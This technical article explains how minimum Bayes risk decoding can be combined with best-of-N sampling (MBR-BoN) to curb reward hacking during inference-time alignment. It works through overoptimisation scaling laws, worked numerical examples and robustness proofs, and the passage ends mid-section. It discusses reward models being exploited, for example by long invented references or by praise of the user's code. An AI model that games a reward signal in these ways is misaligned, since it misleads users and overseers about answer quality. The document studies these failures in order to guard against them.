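# Minimum Bayes risk decoding as a regulariser against reward hacking in inference-time alignment

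## Best-of-N sampling, reward hacking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Inference-time alignment steers a language model towards answers that people prefer, without retraining it. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, so an operator can sample several different answers and keep one. The usual method is best-of-N sampling (BoN), which draws N answers, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The reward model is a second network trained to predict human preferences. Because it makes mistakes, choosing the highest score can select an answer that the reward model has overrated. Reward hacking occurs when selection raises the score while true quality stalls or falls.

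Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is an older selection rule from speech recognition and machine translation. It needs no reward model, and in its common form it returns the candidate most similar to all the others. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, proposed adding this preference for typical answers to the reward score used in best-of-N sampling, so that an unusual answer needs a higher reward score to be selected.

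### Scores from human comparisons

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the standard way to build a reward model. For each post on the forum Reddit, the researchers sampled summaries from several sources, including the current and initial versions of their own model, and sent them in pairs to human evaluators, who picked the better one. They then trained a network to predict the log odds that a given summary would win. If R(x, y) is the network's score for answer y to prompt x, this amounts to

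P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred to the other, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. The score is a proxy reward because it stands in for a human judgement that nobody has made about this answer.

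The language model that supplies the candidates is the reference policy, written π_ref. With Y_ref for the N answers drawn from it, BoN returns

y_BoN(x) = argmax over y in Y_ref of R(x, y).

Jinnai and colleagues note that best-of-N sampling requires no training of the language model, works on closed models that expose only their outputs, and lets the operator adapt to new preferences by replacing only the reward model. It also performs well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, choosing the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model visited many more websites over 64 attempts. However, the method requires N generations for every prompt.

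### Why the top score misleads

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares BoN to an auction. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and typically overpays because that estimate is too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. BoN likewise picks the answer with the highest estimated quality, and an answer can score highest because it is good or because its score has a large positive error.

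Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the arithmetic for a simple case. Let true quality be X and the error be Z, independent, normally distributed and averaging zero, with the proxy reward equal to X + Z. Then the expected quality of an answer with proxy reward s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If true quality and error vary equally, then on average half of any high score is error. The best of 128 such candidates has a proxy reward of about 3.7 (in standard deviations of true quality), with about 1.8 each from quality and error.

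An answer 1.8 standard deviations above average is still very good, and under this kind of noise a larger N always helps, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues also infer that something other than well-behaved noise must be involved, since true reward did eventually fall in their experiments. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and hard selection on its score then favours answers much longer than is useful.

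Rare, badly overrated answers are enough to produce a rise followed by a fall. Suppose one answer in 200 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every ordinary answer, while its true quality is two standard deviations below average. The other answers follow the simple noise model above.

| N | Chance that the pool contains a flawed answer | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
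| 4 | 2% | 0.7 |
| 16 | 8% | 1.0 |
| 128 | 47% | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −2.0 |

The proxy reward of the winner rises all the way down the table.

### The measured curve

Measuring this effect with human judges requires many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used each proxy to choose among answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and recorded the gold model's scores for the chosen answers.

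They plotted the results against the distance that selection had moved the output from the reference policy. Their measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from the new distribution π, expressed in nats. With d for its square root, the gold reward under BoN followed

R(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon · d),

where α_bon and β_bon are constants fitted to the data. The curve climbs from zero, peaks at d = α_bon / (2β_bon) and is back at zero at twice that distance. The authors settled on this form with data up to N = 1,000 and then ran N up to 60,000 as a test, which makes the fit more convincing than a curve drawn through finished results. Larger proxy models had smaller β_bon, so their curves bent down later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on chance. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly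 little: a 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

These results come from GPT-3-era models in one environment, and the judge was itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may share errors, in which case a gold model would not detect faults that a person would notice. Still, performance can start to fall at values of N that people use in practice. Jinnai and colleagues cite work by Dubois and co-authors in which BoN got worse once N passed 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that work were wrong, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree.

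For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a slightly different form, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same form fits methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, when gold reward is replaced by the win rate as judged by GPT-4. Its error was half that of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline in win rate and may have made it worse, so length explains at most part of the problem.

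Khalaf and colleagues proved that, if the true reward is bounded and the selection method meets certain conditions, as BoN does, expected true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. The four cases they list include steady improvement and harm from the very first step, and the theorem does not determine which one a given reward model will produce.

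### How far best-of-N moves from the reference policy

For BoN the KL divergence has a standard expression:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For a given answer, u is the share of the reference policy's probability on answers with an equal or lower proxy reward. A random draw from the policy has u spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density, which equals log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

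The expression gives 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and about 3.86 at N = 128. It grows so slowly that, according to OpenAI, reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples.

The derivation treats u as continuous, which fails when single answers have non-negligible probability. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the expression is in general only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. BoN can at most make it return the better one every time, a divergence of log 2 (0.69 nats), but the expression grows without limit as N increases. They also proved that if no single answer has probability above δ, the expression overestimates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so it is close when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice in the pool. For N = 128, this guarantees an error below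 0.01 nats if δ is under about 3 in 10 million, a condition that long free-form replies may well meet but one-word answers will not.

The expression depends on N but not on the reward model. At N = 128, the KL divergence is 3.86 nats whether the reward model is excellent or useless, as long as it gives no tied scores. The divergence measures how strongly the operator has selected, but not whether it favoured good answers or errors.

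### Penalties in training, and the cost of a smaller N

Developers who train a model on preferences meet the same danger, and their usual protection is a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training process looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β, the regularisation strength, sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, but Jinnai and colleagues point out that it has essentially the same objective and so the same restraint.

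The penalty's benefit is less clear than its popularity suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength in their reinforcement learning runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the run sooner. They add that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

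In BoN, the corresponding remedy is to lower N. This helps because a smaller pool contains fewer extreme errors, but it also leaves fewer excellent answers, since lowering N discards candidates at random. In the illustration above, going from 128 candidates to 16 raises expected quality from 0.0 to 1.0, whereas removing only the flawed answers from the pool of 128 would raise it to 1.8. Recovering some of that 0.8 difference requires information about individual candidates that does not come from the reward model.

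### Choosing by expected utility

MBR decoding supplies one such piece of information. It comes from statistical decision theory, which recommends choosing the action with the best average outcome over everything that might turn out to be true. For text, let U(y, y′) be a utility function, a measure of how well answer y serves if y′ is the correct one. Nobody knows the correct answer at the time of choosing, so the rule averages over the possibilities:

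y_MBR(x) = argmax over y of E[U(y, y′)], with y′ drawn from the model.

The older literature states the same rule with losses in place of utilities. An expected loss is a Bayes risk, hence the name.

Neither the search over all texts nor the exact average is feasible. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, use one set of samples for both jobs. They draw N answers, treat them as the only candidates, and score each by its average utility against the whole set:

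(1/N) Σ U(y, y′), summed over y′ in Y_ref.

This average is the MBR objective. Computing it requires a utility for every pair, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of N. A pool of 128 has 8,128 distinct pairs.

Kumar and Byrne (2004) note in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* that MBR decoding should average over the true distribution of human-quality translations, but uses the model's own distribution because no one has the true one. So its quality depends on how closely correct answers resemble what the model usually produces.

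Maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, the more obvious rule, returns the most probable output. Kumar and Byrne show that it is a special case of MBR decoding in which the loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else. They call that loss very harsh because it penalises a near-perfect translation as much as nonsense.

Eikema and Aziz point out that a sentence has a vast number of acceptable translations and that a translation model spreads its probability thinly across them. For 87% of their Sinhala-to-English test sentences, 1,000 samples produced 1,000 different translations. No good translation then stands out by probability, and a bad one can be the most probable. Earlier research had found that a translation system's most probable output is often the empty string. Yet when the empty string appeared at all among Eikema and Aziz's 1,000 samples for a sentence, it appeared only about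 once. Average utility can distinguish a good translation from the empty string even though both are rare, because the good translation shares words with hundreds of paraphrases among the samples and the empty string shares none.

### From speech recognition to language models

Kumar and Byrne took minimum Bayes risk decoding from work on speech recognition that Vaibhava Goel and Byrne had published in 2000. Speech engineers wanted it because recognisers usually minimise the chance of getting a sentence wrong anywhere, while engineers evaluate them by the number of wrong words (Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney, *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors*). *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Goel, Kumar and Byrne, 2004) reports improvements over MAP decoding from re-scoring lists of likely transcripts. The gains were limited, however,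 and Schlüter and colleagues observe that the two rules often reach the same decision.

Kumar and Byrne re-scored lists of 1,000 candidate translations from Chinese and called the winner a "consensus translation", the one closest on average to all the likely ones. Eikema and Aziz revived the idea for neural systems, using random samples instead of lists of the most probable outputs. They drew 30 samples per sentence and used METEOR, a measure of similarity between translations, as the utility. Averaged over six translation directions on test texts, MBR decoding scored 28.8, against 28.6 for beam search (the standard approximation to MAP decoding) and 22.4 for a single random sample. MBR scored higher than beam search where training data were scarce (26.0 against 24.3) but lower between German and English (34.4 against 37.1). These are METEOR scores, so the comparison favours MBR, which used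 the same measure to choose its translations.

The method then spread to general language models. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) described modern generation techniques in terms of minimum Bayes risk decoding, and Jinnai and colleagues list summarisation, text simplification and reasoning among its uses.

### The most central candidate

With a similarity measure as the utility, the MBR objective has a simple geometric meaning. Jinnai and colleagues compute an embedding for each answer, a vector that represents its meaning, and take U to be the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Scale each embedding e(y) to length 1, and the cosine becomes the product e(y)·e(y′). The average over the pool is then

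(1/N) Σ e(y)·e(y′) = e(y)·m,

where m is the mean of all the embeddings. MBR decoding therefore returns the candidate that points most nearly in the direction of the average answer. Statisticians call the most central member of a set its medoid. Take four answers, three of which have similarity 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to the fourth. Counting each answer's similarity of 1 to itself, the three score 0.75 and the outlier 0.4.

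An answer that wins because of a rare feature that the reward model overrates will often be an outlier in the pool, provided the embedding captures that feature. If the feature is common in the pool, the average embedding shifts towards it and the MBR objective does not penalise the answer for it.

The answer most similar on average to the other samples may not be a good one, because average similarity doesn't depend on what people like. In Eikema and Aziz's translation experiment, an oracle with access to the human reference chose from the same 30 samples as MBR decoding and scored 32.0, against 28.8 for MBR. The samples therefore included better translations than the ones MBR chose, but finding them requires some signal of quality. A reward model provides such a signal, though with errors.

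## How the combined selection rule works

MBR-BoN, the rule that Jinnai and colleagues propose, gives each candidate two scores and adds them. The first is the proxy reward. The second is β times the MBR objective, the candidate's average utility against the whole pool. The candidate with the highest total wins:

y_MBR-BoN(x) = argmax over y in Y_ref of [ R(x, y) + β · (1/N) Σ U(y, y′) ], summed over y′ in Y_ref.

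The operator sets β, which is zero or positive. At β = 0 the second term disappears and the rule is BoN. Dividing the whole expression by β > 0 leaves the order of the candidates unchanged and turns the reward term into R(x, y)/β, which shrinks towards zero as β grows. In the limit, only the average utility counts and the rule is MBR decoding. With a finite pool, the rule selects the MBR choice for every β above some finite value.

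### From a prompt to an answer

With embeddings as the basis of the utility, the procedure has six steps.

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy.
2. Run the reward model on each answer.
3. Run an embedding model on each answer and scale the resulting vector to length 1.
4. For each answer, average the cosines between its embedding and all N embeddings in the pool.
5. Multiply that average by β and add it to the reward.
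6. Return the answer with the highest total.

In step 1, Jinnai and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per prompt, each at most 256 tokens (word fragments) long. They used nucleus sampling, which restricts each next token to the most probable ones that together hold 90% of the probability, so the pool leaves out the model's least likely word choices. For step 3 they used a publicly available sentence encoder based on MPNet. The average in step 4 includes each answer's cosine of 1 with itself, which adds 1/N to every average and so never changes which answer wins.

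None of the steps uses the probabilities that the language model assigned to its answers, so MBR-BoN, like BoN, works with closed models.

### Four candidates

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose a pool contains four answers whose embeddings are arrows of length 1 at 0° (A), 10° (B), −10° (C) and 60° (D). The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. For B, the cosines with A, B, C and D are 0.985, 1, 0.940 and 0.643, which average 0.892. The table lists each answer's average similarity, its reward and its total at three values of β.

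| Answer | Angle | Proxy reward | Average cosine | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 2 | Total at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0.9 | 0.867 | 1.33 | 2.63 | 5.24 |
| B | 10° | 1.0 | 0.892 | 1.45 | 2.78 | 5.46 |
| C | −10° | 1.3 | 0.817 | 1.71 | 2.93 | 5.38 |
| D | 60° | 1.5 | 0.621 | 1.81 | 2.74 | 4.61 |

The rule selects D at β = 0.5, C at β = 2 and B at β = 5. D leads C by 0.2 in reward and trails it by 0.195 in average cosine, so their totals are equal at β = 0.2/0.195, or about 1.02. C leads B by 0.3 in reward and trails it by 0.075 in average cosine, so the next switch is at about 3.99. The rule agrees with BoN below 1.02 and with MBR decoding above 3.99. Between those values it returns C, which neither of the two older rules would choose.

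A does not win at any value of β, although it lies exactly in the middle of the cluster formed by A, B and C. D shifts the average of the pool towards itself, to an angle of 14°. B is the answer nearest to that average, and it also has a higher reward than A.

As β increases, the winning answer's reward falls or stays the same, and its average cosine rises or stays the same. Suppose one answer wins at some β and another wins at a larger β. Only the weight on average cosine has increased, so the new winner must have the higher average cosine. It lost at the smaller β despite this, so it must have the lower reward. Raising β therefore trades proxy reward for typicality, but in jumps, because the pool contains only N answers.

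A reasonable compromise can lose at every β. If C's reward were 1.1 instead of 1.3, C would still have a higher reward than B and a higher average cosine than D, but the rule would switch directly from D to B at a β of about 1.85. C needs a reward of at least 1.14 to win at any β. The same can happen with any rule that adds two scores with a fixed weight.

### Identical scores, different true quality

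The rule's value depends on the answers' true quality, which the table does not show. Suppose the prompt asks why a program crashes. A, B and C give the same line of code as the cause, in slightly different words, and D gives a different cause.

In one case, D is a long, confident, wrong answer with invented references, and the reward model overrates that style. BoN would return D because of this error, but MBR-BoN with any β between 1.02 and 3.99 returns C, the highest-scoring of the ordinary answers.

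Now suppose D is the only answer that found the real cause of the crash. The reward model correctly scores it highest. With the same β, the combined rule still rejects D and returns C, which fixes nothing, so the user would have been better off with plain BoN.

Or suppose that the reward model overrates praise, and that A, B and C all open by praising the user's code while D goes straight to the problem. D still has the highest reward, so reward alone would select it. But A, B and C have a high average similarity, partly because they share the exploit, and the combined rule selects one of them instead.

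MBR-BoN returns C in all three cases because its inputs, the four rewards and the four average cosines, are the same in each. Whether the rule helps over many prompts depends on how often the reward model has scored an outlier too highly and how often a high-scoring outlier is actually a good response.

The result also depends on how common an exploit is in the pool. If two more answers identical to D are added, D makes up half of a pool of six. Its average cosine rises from 0.621 to 0.747, and C's falls from 0.817 to 0.658. D now beats C on both scores, and the rule selects D until β reaches about 8.15, when B overtakes it. If D is an exploit, removing it now takes eight times as much regularisation as before. A language model that earlier training had pushed towards an exploit could well produce a pool like this.

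The penalty on a rare exploit stays about the same as N grows, because drawing more samples does not by itself make the exploit look typical. If one answer in 200 is badly overrated, a pool of 1,000 contains about five of them, but they still make up only half a percent of the pool and hardly shift its average.

### What β measures

An average cosine has no units, but a reward is in the units of its reward model. β must therefore be in those units too, so that the two terms can be added. It is the number of reward points that one unit of average cosine is worth. At β = 2, an answer whose average cosine is 0.1 lower than another's needs a reward more than 0.2 points higher to be chosen over it.

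When a reward model is trained on pairs of answers, as is standard, differences in reward translate into predicted preferences. D's lead of 0.2 over C corresponds to a 55% chance that a person would prefer D. At β = 2, D's lower similarity lowers its score by 0.39 points relative to C, so D would have needed a predicted chance of about 60% to win. A β of 2 is therefore mild in this pool, since it changes the reward model's choice only where the predicted preference between the two answers was close to 50%.

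Now multiply every reward by ten. BoN makes the same choice as before, since the order of the answers has not changed. But the switching points of MBR-BoN move from 1.02 and 3.99 to 10.2 and 39.9. Two reward models that rank all answers identically can thus need values of β that differ by a factor of ten, and the values themselves say nothing about which model is more trustworthy. An earlier version of the paper by Jinnai and colleagues used β = 0.5 with one reward model and β = 20 with another for the same language model and dataset, which does not mean that the second reward model needed forty times as much restraint. (Adding a constant to every reward, by contrast, has no effect on either rule.)

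Even with a single reward model, the effect of a given β varies by prompt. If a prompt has one short factual answer, the candidates may be so alike that their average cosines differ by only 0.01. A β of 2 can then overturn a reward lead of at most 0.02. On an open-ended request, where the averages might differ by 0.2, the same β can overturn a lead of up to 0.4. This is arguably sensible, since a pool of near-identical answers has no outliers to guard against, but it means β alone does not determine how often the rule and BoN choose different candidates.

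Jinnai and colleagues' formula uses the raw reward scores. An operator could make β more comparable across reward models by dividing the rewards in each pool by their standard deviation. But when all the answers are about equally good, this would magnify tiny differences in reward, many of which are noise.

The operator has to find β by experiment, using a development set of prompts with a better measure of quality than the proxy reward. Jinnai and colleagues name this as the main drawback of the method. But trying another value takes little compute, because the samples, rewards and average cosines do not depend on β. The operator repeats only the addition and the final choice, whereas RLHF or DPO would require another training run.

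### The cost of comparing candidates

MBR decoding has a reputation for being slow because of its pairwise comparisons. Cosine similarity avoids them, since an answer's average cosine with the pool is just e(y)·m, the inner product of its embedding with the mean embedding. In the four-answer example the mean embedding is (0.867, 0.217) and B's embedding is (0.985, 0.174). Their inner product is

0.985 × 0.867 + 0.174 × 0.217 = 0.892,

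the figure that the four separate comparisons gave.

The program therefore adds up the N embeddings once and then computes one inner product per answer. This gives exactly the same result as computing every pair, and doubling N only doubles the work. Even a program that computes all the pairs runs the embedding network only 128 times, and the pairwise products take very little time on modern hardware.

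Jinnai and colleagues measured the running time with 128 answers per prompt on one NVIDIA T4 graphics processor. Generating the answers took 134 seconds, scoring them with the reward model took 0.1 seconds, and computing the MBR values took 2 seconds, so the extra term added about 1.5% to BoN's running time. But they did not use software optimised for fast generation, and the times may include writing logs to cloud storage. If better software generated the answers twenty times faster, in 6.7 seconds, the same 2 seconds would add nearly 30%. Even then, most of the time would go to generating the 128 answers, which BoN already requires.

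Other utility functions can require much more computation. In *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2024) studied this problem for machine translation, where researchers often use utilities designed to measure translation quality. Their solution, reference aggregation, generalises the mean-embedding trick by averaging the representations of all the sampled answers into one artificial reference and scoring each candidate once against it. How well this works depends on how the utility is built.

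chrF compares two texts by the short character sequences they share. A program can count the sequences in each sample and average the counts. Vamvas and Sennrich say that this slightly changes the definition of chrF but is otherwise exact. With 1,024 samples per sentence, averaging reduced the time needed to compute utilities by 82% without hurting translation quality.

COMET is a neural network trained on human judgements of translations. It embeds the candidate, the reference and the source sentence separately, then computes a score from the three vectors with a further network. Aggregation averages the reference embeddings, but this is only an approximation, because the network's score for an average reference is not the average of its scores for the individual references. Aggregation cut the time to compute utilities from 23.1 seconds per sentence to 1.1. Quality, as measured by a separate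 metric, fell from 74.93 to 74.67, which preserved about 85% of the gain over beam search, which scored 73.17.

BLEURT, another trained metric, encodes each candidate and reference together, so there are no separate reference representations to average, and the network has to run again for every pair. The same is true of any utility computed by a network that processes two answers together. Comparing 1,024 samples with one another using such a utility takes about a million runs.

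Pruning reduces that number. One can compare the candidates with only some of the samples, or use a faster utility to eliminate most candidates before applying the slower one. Cheng and Vlachos, as summarised by Vamvas and Sennrich, remove candidates in rounds while increasing the number of references. Vamvas and Sennrich combined pruning with aggregation by ranking the 1,024 candidates against the average reference, keeping the best 20, and running the full comparison on those. With COMET, this took 1.5 seconds and scored 74.87, almost as high as the complete calculation.

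These shortcuts were designed for MBR decoding alone and need a small change for MBR-BoN. An answer with a low average utility may still have the highest combined score because of its reward, so the pruning has to use the combined score. Some answers can also be pruned by reward without any approximation. If the utility lies between 0 and 1, the second term adds at most β to an answer's score, so an answer whose reward is more than β below the highest in the pool cannot be selected. The program can drop it as a candidate before comparing any answers, while keeping it as a reference for the others. With a small β, this may leave only a handful of candidates.

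### From RBoN to MBR-BoN

Jinnai and colleagues called the method regularised best-of-N sampling (RBoN) in the first version of their paper, from April 2024, and later research still uses that name even though the method has since been renamed. They started from the RLHF objective with its KL penalty, but searched for the best single answer instead of the best policy. This amounts to considering only N policies, each of which always returns one particular candidate.

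For a policy that always returns y, the KL divergence from the reference policy is −log π_ref(y|x). Their first variant, RBoN-KL, was therefore

argmax over y in Y_ref of [ R(x, y) + β · log π_ref(y|x) ].

As β grows, this rule approaches MAP decoding within the pool and takes on its weaknesses. Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of an answer, so a long answer usually receives a larger penalty than a short one with the same content. RBoN-KL also needs access to the model's probabilities, which a closed model may not provide. Jinnai and colleagues found that RBoN-KL improved only marginally on BoN.

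The second variant, RBoN-WD, replaced the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving the probability mass of one distribution onto another. When one of the distributions puts all its mass on y, this distance is simply the average cost between y and the samples in the pool. Take the cost between two answers to be 1 minus their cosine. The score of an answer is then

R(x, y) − β · (1 − average cosine) = R(x, y) + β · (average cosine) − β.

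The last β is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one is selected. At β = 2, it lowers all four totals in the example by 2, and C is still selected. RBoN-WD with this cost and MBR-BoN with cosine utility are therefore the same rule.

An earlier version of the paper mentioned MBR decoding under related work, as a close relative of the Wasserstein term. The version published in April 2025 at NAACL, a major conference on language processing, made it central to the method. It put the minimum Bayes risk objective in the title, introduced the name MBR-BoN, and moved the KL variant to an appendix. The new form is easier to read and program because it requires no knowledge of optimal transport, the branch of mathematics behind the Wasserstein distance. It also makes clear that the operator can use any utility function, including one that does not correspond to a distance.

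*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the names RBoN-KL and RBoN-WD. This follow-up, whose authors include all four from the original paper, appeared two months before the original's conference version. It describes the original rule as a heuristic, introduced without an analysis of why the extra term should help against an unreliable reward model.

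## What the mathematics says the consensus term does

Jinnai and colleagues justify the second term of MBR-BoN by proving that the candidate with the highest MBR objective is also the closest to the whole pool in Wasserstein distance. The short proof shows what kind of closeness the rule favours.

### Moving a point mass

Let P and Q be two probability distributions over the candidate answers, and let c(y, y′) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from answer y to answer y′. A transport plan specifies a non-negative amount of probability to move from each answer y to each answer y′. The amounts moved from an answer must add up to its probability under P, and the amounts moved to it must add up to its probability under Q. Many plans usually meet these conditions. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost among them, so computing it is an optimisation problem.

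Now let P put all its probability on one answer y, and let Q be the distribution of the pool, with 1/N on each sample. Only y has any probability to send, so whatever arrives at y′ must come from y. That leaves a single possible plan, which sends 1/N from y to every sample, and its cost is

W(y) = (1/N) Σ c(y, y′), summed over y′ in Y_ref.

If c = −U, this distance is the MBR objective with its sign reversed, so the answer with the smallest distance has the highest average utility and is the MBR choice.

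The cost used in RBoN-WD, 1 − cosine, leads to the same choice. In the earlier example, it gives distances of 0.133 for A, 0.108 for B, 0.183 for C and 0.379 for D.

The proof uses no property of the utility U, so the proposition would hold even if U counted shared commas. MBR decoding would then return the answer closest to the pool in its use of commas. The result identifies what the extra term measures, but whether that term helps against reward hacking depends on the utility and on the reward model's errors.

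All four distances are also above zero, because a single answer can't match the whole pool unless all the answers are alike. A policy that picks a candidate at random reproduces the pool exactly, so its distance is zero. With a large β, MBR-BoN returns the centre of the reference policy's answers and loses their variety.

Jinnai and colleagues also tested the link to centrality experimentally. They used a fine-tuned version of the language model Mistral 7B to sample 128 answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public preference-learning dataset. They reduced the answers' embeddings to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and measured each answer's distance from the centre. This distance had a correlation with the MBR objective of −0.57 with two components and −0.85 with ten. In a translation task with a different utility, the correlations were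 −0.39 and −0.67.

Much of this correlation follows from the definitions. For embeddings of length 1 with mean m,

|e(y) − m|² = 1 + |m|² − 2 e(y)·m,

and e(y)·m is the MBR objective. With all the dimensions included, the squared distance and the objective would have a correlation of exactly −1. The more informative result is that an answer's log-probability had almost no correlation with its distance from the centre (about 0.08 with ten components). A probability-based penalty and a similarity-based penalty therefore restrain selection in quite different ways.

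### What the KL divergence measures instead

RBoN-KL penalises an answer y by −log π_ref(y|x), which depends only on the probability of that exact string, whereas the Wasserstein distance depends on how similar y is to the rest of the pool.

Jinnai and colleagues illustrate the difference between KL divergence and Wasserstein distance with the sentences "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." KL divergence treats these simply as two different outcomes, so a policy that always gives the first has an infinite divergence from one that always gives the second. The Wasserstein distance between the two policies is the distance between the two sentences, which is close to zero with any sensible embedding.

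Conversely, the Wasserstein distance can be small even when the difference matters a great deal. "Take this with alcohol" and "Do not take this with alcohol" share most of their words, and an embedding may place them close together.

Jinnai and colleagues also argue that a reliable lower bound on a KL divergence requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the divergence. This matters when the probabilities are unknown, as with a closed model. If an operator has only a pool of 128 different answers, each has a probability of 1/128 in the pool and therefore the same divergence, log 128 or 4.85 nats, so a KL penalty cannot distinguish between them. The Wasserstein distance can, because it also depends on how different the answers are from one another. But when the operator can read the model's probabilities, as RBoN-KL requires, −log π_ref(y|x) is known exactly and needs no estimate.

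Their numerical example is harder to interpret. For a prompt about actors who began on Broadway, they report KL values between 627 and 5,870 over 128 sampled answers. The experiments limited answers to 256 tokens. Even with a vocabulary of a million tokens, there would be only about e^3537 answers of that length, so a sampler would practically never draw one with a probability of e^−5870. The largest values are therefore probably not −log π_ref(y|x) in nats.

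### Returning a random candidate

Ichihara and colleagues approached the question through robust optimisation, the study of choices that hold up under the worst case in some set of possibilities. For this they changed the method. Stochastic RBoN (SRBoN) chooses a probability distribution π over the candidates and then draws the answer from it. The distribution maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · (distance between π and π_ref), with y drawn from π,

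where the distance is either the KL divergence (SRBoN-KL) or the Wasserstein distance (SRBoN-WD).

In the well-known solution to SRBoN-KL, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). Every candidate keeps some probability, but probability moves from candidates with low rewards to those with high rewards.

SRBoN-WD has a simple solution too, although the paper does not write it out. Any transport plan starts from the reference probabilities and moves them to new places. Moving a unit from y′ to y earns R(x, y) and costs β · c(y′, y). Nothing restricts where the probability may end up, so each unit can go wherever this difference is largest. The method is therefore equivalent to drawing a candidate y′ at random and returning

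argmax over y of [ R(x, y) − β · c(y′, y) ].

The randomly drawn candidate remains the output unless another candidate's reward is higher by enough to justify moving to it. MBR-BoN, by contrast, must move all the probability to a single candidate, including probability that starts on candidates far from it.

The table applies both rules to the four-answer example, with a reference probability of 25% for each answer.

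| β | SRBoN-WD returns | MBR-BoN returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | D always | D |
| 2 | C 75%, D 25% | C |
| 5 | C 50%, B 25%, D 25% | B |
| 30 | A, B, C and D, 25% each | B |

At β = 0 both rules are BoN. As β grows, SRBoN-WD reverts to random sampling from the reference policy, and MBR-BoN settles on the central answer. Because D has the highest reward, SRBoN-WD never gains by moving from D to another candidate, so it returns D at least 25% of the time at every β. If D is an exploit, SRBoN-WD can reduce its frequency to the reference policy's rate but no lower, while MBR-BoN can remove it completely. In the authors' simulations, SRBoN-WD did not generally beat MBR-BoN, and SRBoN-KL did badly.

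### Which reward errors the penalties guard against

Suppose the reward model overrates answer y by ε(y), so that the true reward is R(x, y) − ε(y). The two robustness theorems describe the penalised objective as a game between the operator and an imaginary opponent. The operator picks a distribution π, then the opponent picks the most harmful ε from a limited set. The operator's best choice is the SRBoN distribution. The penalty determines the shape of the set, and β determines its size.

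For SRBoN-KL, Ichihara and colleagues take the result from earlier research by Brekelmans and co-authors. The opponent may choose any errors that satisfy

Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(ε(y)/β) ≤ 1, summed over the candidates.

By Jensen's inequality, the most damaging choice in the set is ε(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y|x)), which overrates exactly the answers that the operator has made more likely. Its average under π is β times the KL divergence, so the expected true reward is the expected proxy reward minus the KL penalty.

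This condition allows the reward model to overrate rare answers badly but common answers only slightly. It can overrate an answer with a reference probability of one half by at most 0.69β, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 by up to 6.9β. It also may not overrate answers on average over the reference policy. A weakness of the condition is that it uses the probability of an exact string. A long reply may have a probability of e^−300, which permits an error of up to 300β, and a harmless paraphrase can have a very different limit from the original.

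For SRBoN-WD, the condition compares answers in pairs:

|ε(y) − ε(y′)| ≤ β · c(y, y′) for all candidates y and y′.

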